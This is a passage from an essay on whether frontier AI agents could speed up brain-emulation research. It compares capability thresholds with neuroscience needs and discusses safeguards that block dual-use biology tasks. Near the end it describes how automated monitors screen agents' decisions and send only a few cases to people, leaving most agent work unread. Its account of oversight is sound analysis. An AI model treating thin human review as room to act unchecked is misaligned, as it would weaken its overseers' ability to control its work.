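The newest models might help with parts of the work. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its life-science benchmarks, including protein design, organic chemistry and bioinformatics (the analysis of biological data with software). Protein design is relevant to the molecular tags that Dalrymple considered the most likely cause of failure. But a high score on a benchmark's design or prediction tasks doesn't show that a tag will survive repeated washing in a swollen slice of human brain.

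Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes progress on CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI receives the code and data behind a published paper, reruns everything and checks whether it gets the same results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. An agent with this skill could rerun the Berkeley fly model on each new wiring map and report which predictions changed. That would save researchers time, but it depends on existing data, which structure-to-function modelling mostly lacks.

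Neuroscientists may be getting more help from agents than published results show. Many presumably use them to write analysis code, and papers don't have to mention it. Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up neuroscience either, and laboratories don't have a company's central records of what its agents did.

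The safeguards that developers add when a general model reaches a danger threshold also make it less useful to biologists. Fable 5.1, the publicly available version, blocks some biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons. Anthropic relaxes these blocks for scientists it has vetted. A group that traces axons would rarely be blocked, but a group that designs viruses to carry genes into neurons might need approval. OpenAI's safeguards can also slow or stop legitimate work, and the company warns that this may happen just because an agent runs for a long time.

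### Danger came first, for the agents that companies chose to build

The table sets the abilities that companies treat as dangerous beside their likely use in an emulation project.

| Ability | Latest rating | Use to an emulation project |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking well-protected systems | Critical for GPT-6 Astra | Almost none |
| Helping a novice make a known weapon | Reached by Opus 5.5 (CB-1) | Slight, through general laboratory knowledge |
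| Replacing rare experts in biology | Not reached by Opus 5.5 (CB-2) | Large, in the search for missing mechanisms |
| Doubling the pace of AI research | Not reached by Opus 5.5 | Large, if the skill carries over |

General agents have passed a threshold in two abilities that are of little use for emulation, but not in the two that would help it most. No public evidence suggests that they have brought emulation forward by years, let alone decades. They therefore became dangerous before they brought the benefit, as one would expect if the objection is right.

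This supports the objection less strongly than it might seem, because an AI can study neurons without being good at hacking. OpenAI's models became dangerous in this way after the company trained them heavily on code, which it wanted for its products and research. A developer who cared only about neuroscience could leave out much of that training, as the commenter on Critch's essay suggested. The resulting AI would be less useful, since agents that write software well help in almost every laboratory. But the order in which one company's models acquired their skills doesn't prove that a useful scientific AI must learn hacking first.

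The record is also not evidence against narrow tools. PATHFINDER improved tracing without crossing any of these thresholds, and Astra's hacking does not change what an image network can do.

Supporters of the plan can also reply that hardly anyone has tried. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work in the whole field, while about 30,000 agents run at any one time on a single internal platform at Anthropic, or 60 for every emulation researcher. Money is part of the difference. The median researcher at OpenAI now uses more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Giving 500 emulation researchers as much would cost $75 million a year, three-quarters of what the MICrONS program cost in total.

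The reply is reasonable but limited. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report on the older model Opus 4.6, it agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. That is fair evidence in fields where thousands of people would be trying, but in emulation the lack of reports could mean only that few people have looked.

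More effort would probably not be enough with today's models. Kirgis and colleagues' agents dropped good ideas while leaving much of their budget unspent, so a shortage of money was not the cause. AI companies have put enormous effort into automating their own research, but Anthropic has so far seen no sustained doubling.

A large effort would also change how people supervise the work. In August, Anthropic's monitoring software screened more than a billion decisions by its agents and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automatic review, and passes only about 50 of the most serious cases to people. In an emulation project on the same scale, neuroscientists could not review each choice the agents made. People could still decide which experiments to run, but much of the evidence for those decisions would come from work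 that nobody had read.

The models are improving quickly, so the comparison may look different within a year or two. The share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic rose from about 1 to 26 per cent in roughly six months. Agents that led most of a neuroscience laboratory's work might save it a great deal of time. By then they would probably also be better at hacking, unless their developers had held that skill back. The expertise they needed to find missing mechanisms would also bring them closer to CB-2.
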